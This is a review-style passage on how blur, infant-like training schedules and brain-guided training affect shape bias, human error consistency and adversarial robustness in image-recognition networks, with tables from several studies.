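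Networks also forget what they learn from blurred pictures. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, trained a small convolutional network in five stages, each with sharper pictures than the last. It learned to recognise the blurriest pictures in the first stage, but its accuracy on them dropped to zero as soon as the second began. With a mixed schedule, which kept some blurred pictures in every later stage, the ability lasted. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, with the cutoffs converted to cycles per image:

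| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 0% | 32% |
| Below 18 | 21% | 48% |
| Below 30 | 36% | 50% |
| Below 48 | 48% | 51% |
| Unfiltered | 60% | 51% |

Mixed training lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by 9 points. In a ten-way test, 28 people were nearly three times as accurate as the ordinary network on the blurriest pictures, although they had not practised on blurred ones. The mixed network was slightly more accurate than the people. But Avberšek and colleagues found no clear change in how the networks represented unfiltered pictures, so the network had learned to recognise blurred pictures without becoming noticeably more human in other respects.

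Blur training doesn't reproduce the narrow human recognition channel either. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that a network trained on blurred and sharp pictures could recognise objects across a broader range of frequency bands than other networks. Jang and Tong found that units in most of their blur-trained networks also responded to a wider range of frequencies.

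### A training schedule based on infant vision

Babies see the world blurred, with little contrast and little colour, and their vision improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. The pictures become sharper and more colourful as training goes on, and fainter waves gradually appear. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, the researchers delete every wave in a picture whose strength is below a threshold:

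$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the power of the picture's strongest wave, and C_t is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how quickly it falls. The threshold is the same at all frequencies, so it removes any wave that is too faint, whether coarse or fine. In photographs, the faint waves are usually the ones that carry fine detail.

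Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the schedule separately on a ResNet-50:

| Training schedule | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 |
| Blur only | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast only | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Removing faint waves raised shape bias far more than removing fine ones. Lu and colleagues got largely the same results when they replaced the uniform threshold with one that followed the human CSF at each age, so copying the human frequency curve added little. Adversarial training also seems to remove features mainly because they are weak.

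The comparison probably understates the effect blur can have. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than sharpness, so the contrast schedule affected more of the training. All the networks, including the ordinary one, also saw some randomly blurred pictures as part of routine augmentation. Jang and Tong's strong blur, which lasted throughout training, had a much larger effect on shape bias.

Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the stages of the schedule than when they kept the natural order. Their networks also stayed tolerant of blur, unlike Avberšek and colleagues' gradually trained network, perhaps because routine augmentation kept supplying blurred pictures.

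The full schedule lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 4 points, while a milder version raised it by 2 points and still reached a shape bias of 0.70. In a test with shapes hidden in scenes, the strongest version recognised 36 percent of the shapes, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. At high severities, the balanced version at least doubled accuracy on noise, blur and several kinds of bad weather. But the 16 corruptions in the test did not include fog or reduced contrast, where networks that favour low frequencies tend to do worst. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports that models trained on videos with infant-like colour, sharpness and motion are more robust to corruptions.

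Accuracy under the adversarial attack PGD rose from 11 to 39 percent, but the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a quarter of one brightness step and about a thirtieth of the common limit of 8 steps. Rounding the pixels to whole steps would remove such a change. Jang and Tong used the same tiny limit. Lu and colleagues also report that their network beat adversarially trained ones on "black-box attacks", but these were random noise, not changes computed to fool a particular model.

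### Blurring only the test pictures

A trained model can also make more human-like mistakes without retraining. Imagen, an image generator that can also act as a classifier, made more human-like errors than other models, which earlier researchers credited to its generative training. Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 pixels across, which removes fine detail, so Wolff and colleagues tried blurring the pictures given to ordinary classifiers.

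They used 17 sets of altered pictures that people had seen for 200 milliseconds each. The main model was a large version of OpenCLIP:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred (σ = 2.5 pixels) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
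| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Average person | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring the test pictures was enough to beat Imagen on error consistency, so generative training isn't needed to explain Imagen's score. Most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tested also became more human-like with some blur.

Error consistency corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

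Here p_obs is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Roughly, if the averages in the table came from a single set of pictures, agreement between the model and a typical person would rise from about 73 to 75 percent, while chance agreement would fall from 62 to 60 percent. Part of the gain therefore comes from the model's accuracy dropping to the human level.

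However, the additional mistakes don't look random. On the same assumption, about two-thirds of the accuracy the model lost was on pictures the person also got wrong, compared with only about a fifth if the mistakes had been random. High-pass filtering drastically lowered accuracy and gave low error consistency, so not every filter has this effect.

Wolff and colleagues also used a program to search for the best filter while keeping the model fixed. The filter it found was again low-pass and gave an error consistency of 0.38. They fitted the filter's 12,544 values to fewer than 12,000 pictures and tested it on the same pictures, so its small lead over the simple blur means little. The fitting also penalised large filter values, which may have favoured removing fine waves because those waves have little energy.

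The best blur roughly matches the human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) for images shown for 200 milliseconds. At such short exposures, sensitivity to low frequencies falls less far below the peak than it does at longer exposures, so the human curve is closer to low-pass. The match is less exact than it sounds because the researchers weighted each frequency by its typical energy in photographs, so a mismatch at 10 cycles per degree counted only 1/900 as much as one at a third of a cycle per degree. But filtering the pictures with the human CSF itself gave an error consistency of 0.365, a result that doesn't depend on the weighting.

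Wolff and colleagues propose that the filter works because it gives the model roughly the input that the visual cortex receives. They add that networks may already have the human CSF for long exposures and need adjusting only for short ones. This second suggestion is doubtful because the evidence is mixed on whether networks have a human-like CSF at all.

They did not test adversarial attacks. Error consistency compares answers on a fixed set of pictures, while adversarial robustness depends on the worst picture within some distance of each one, so a model could agree with people on every picture in the set and still fail under every attack. In a 224-pixel picture, the best blur leaves at least 62 percent of the strength of any horizontal or vertical wave up to 14 cycles per image. Guo and colleagues fooled an ImageNet network on every picture using only waves in that range.

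### Training networks towards the human band

Shao and colleagues ran the most direct causal test of whether relying on the frequencies humans use makes networks robust. They trained brain-guided networks to classify pictures while matching the second-to-last layer to brain scans from one of seven human visual areas. Networks matched to areas later in the visual pathway were more robust. Control networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not gain robustness in the same way.

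The correlation of 0.98 between robustness and the share of perturbation power from 28 to 56 cycles per image comes from ten networks, including three controls. Robustness also correlated positively with the share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87) and negatively with the share above 56 (−0.81). The shares must add up to 100 percent, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere. The guided networks also form a series from early to late visual areas, and many other properties could change along that series.

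To separate cause from correlation, Shao and colleagues used phase scrambling to steer new networks towards or away from particular bands:

| Frequencies left intact, in cycles per image | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band, centred within 28–56 | Lower, and lower still with more altered pictures |
| Below 3.5 | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that pass a mild blur or a mixture of blurs | Similar or slightly higher |
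| Human band in some pictures, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
| All except the human band | Lower |
| All except those below 3.5 | Lower, by a larger amount |

If favouring the human band made networks robust, the first row should show a gain. The fourth row rules out the possibility that the band helps only alongside low frequencies. The last two rows show that networks lose less robustness without the structure in the human band than without the coarsest structure.

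Several checks make a failed manipulation unlikely. The perturbation spectra moved towards the intended bands, and the researchers trained five networks for each condition. The low-frequency conditions altered just as many training pictures as the human-band condition, but robustness fell only in the human-band condition, so damaged training data alone can't explain the drop.

The researchers also compared low-frequency training with brain guidance under a matched training recipe. One low-frequency network's spectrum shifted about twice as far as those of the brain-guided networks, yet it was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, whose spectrum had barely shifted at low frequencies. Favouring low frequencies therefore can't account for most of the robustness that brain guidance adds.

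Even the small low-frequency gain seems to depend on the method. When Shao and colleagues filtered the training pictures instead of scrambling them, robustness didn't improve. Their conference abstract, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), also reports no gain from either bias with filtering or a noise-based method.

Li and colleagues' blur layer may have worked better because it stays in place during an attack and weakens the high-frequency changes the attacker makes. Training only encourages a network to prefer certain frequencies, so an attacker can still use the others. Shao and colleagues agree that a constraint built into the network might do more, but warn that such a layer also changes the gradients used for training and attacks, which makes its benefit hard to interpret.

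The effect of a blur also depends on picture size. One of Shao and colleagues' masks copies Li and colleagues' blur of 1.5 pixels, which halves the strength of waves at 4 cycles per image in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture but at 28 in a 224-pixel one. Measured in cycles per image, the same blur pushes a network towards coarse content much less in the larger picture.

The study is also limited to one 18-layer design and 50 classes, and it biases whole networks, whereas neurons within a single brain area prefer many different frequencies. Its results are strong evidence against the human band as the source of brain-guided robustness, but they don't rule out every kind of built-in filter.

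### Robustness as a matter of geometry

Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how a network arranges its internal representations. All the views of one object, from different angles or in different light, produce a cloud of points in the network's feature space. If the clouds for different classes are compact and far apart, a small change to a picture is less likely to carry it across a boundary. Suppose a picture's features lie at distance D from the nearest boundary, and the network enlarges any change to its input by at most a factor L. An attack then needs a change of length

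$$\lVert\delta\rVert\geq\frac{D}{L}$$

Frequency doesn't appear in this formula. But a network that learns features that separate objects and stay stable across views may still come to favour coarse, low-frequency ones, because fine texture varies more.

In earlier work, the group found that brain-guided networks had more compact and more easily separated classes, and that copying only coarse geometric properties of the brain's representations gave some of the robustness. The new experiments fit this account. Shao and colleagues compared the distances between network representations of 1,000 pictures with the distances between brain responses to the same pictures. Frequency-biased networks were hardly closer to the brain than ordinary ones, apart from small gains in two areas, but the brain data came from one person. The account is also incomplete, because Shao and colleagues leave open which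 changes in geometry matter. A network can increase D by amplifying all its features, for example, but this also increases L and gives no protection.

### Matching people's mistakes without matching their robustness

Wolff and colleagues' success with a human-like filter is compatible with Shao and colleagues' failure with the human band, because the two results concern different network failures. The bands also differ. The best blur for matching people's errors leaves only 15 percent of a wave's strength at 28 cycles per image and almost nothing at 56, so it removes most of the band that Shao and colleagues encouraged their networks to use.

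Suppose damage to a picture destroys its coarse outlines but leaves some faint texture. A person can't name the object, but an unfiltered model may still succeed by using the texture. Blurring removes the texture, so the model fails on the same picture as the person, and error consistency rises. The blur doesn't change how the model uses coarse content. If a faint, broad pattern could change the model's answer before blurring, a slightly stronger one can still change it afterward, even though a person would name the object correctly with or without the pattern.

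Filtering can thus remove information that people don't perceive, but it can't supply the stable features that people use. Shao and colleagues make a related point about their own networks, which learned which frequencies to use but not which features to extract from them.

Researchers could test this by measuring both adversarial robustness and error consistency in the same models. They could attack Wolff and colleagues' blurred OpenCLIP with perturbations computed through the blur, and measure the error consistency of Shao and colleagues' brain-guided networks. If the blur improved only error consistency but brain guidance improved both, the features a network learns would matter more for robustness than the frequencies it receives.
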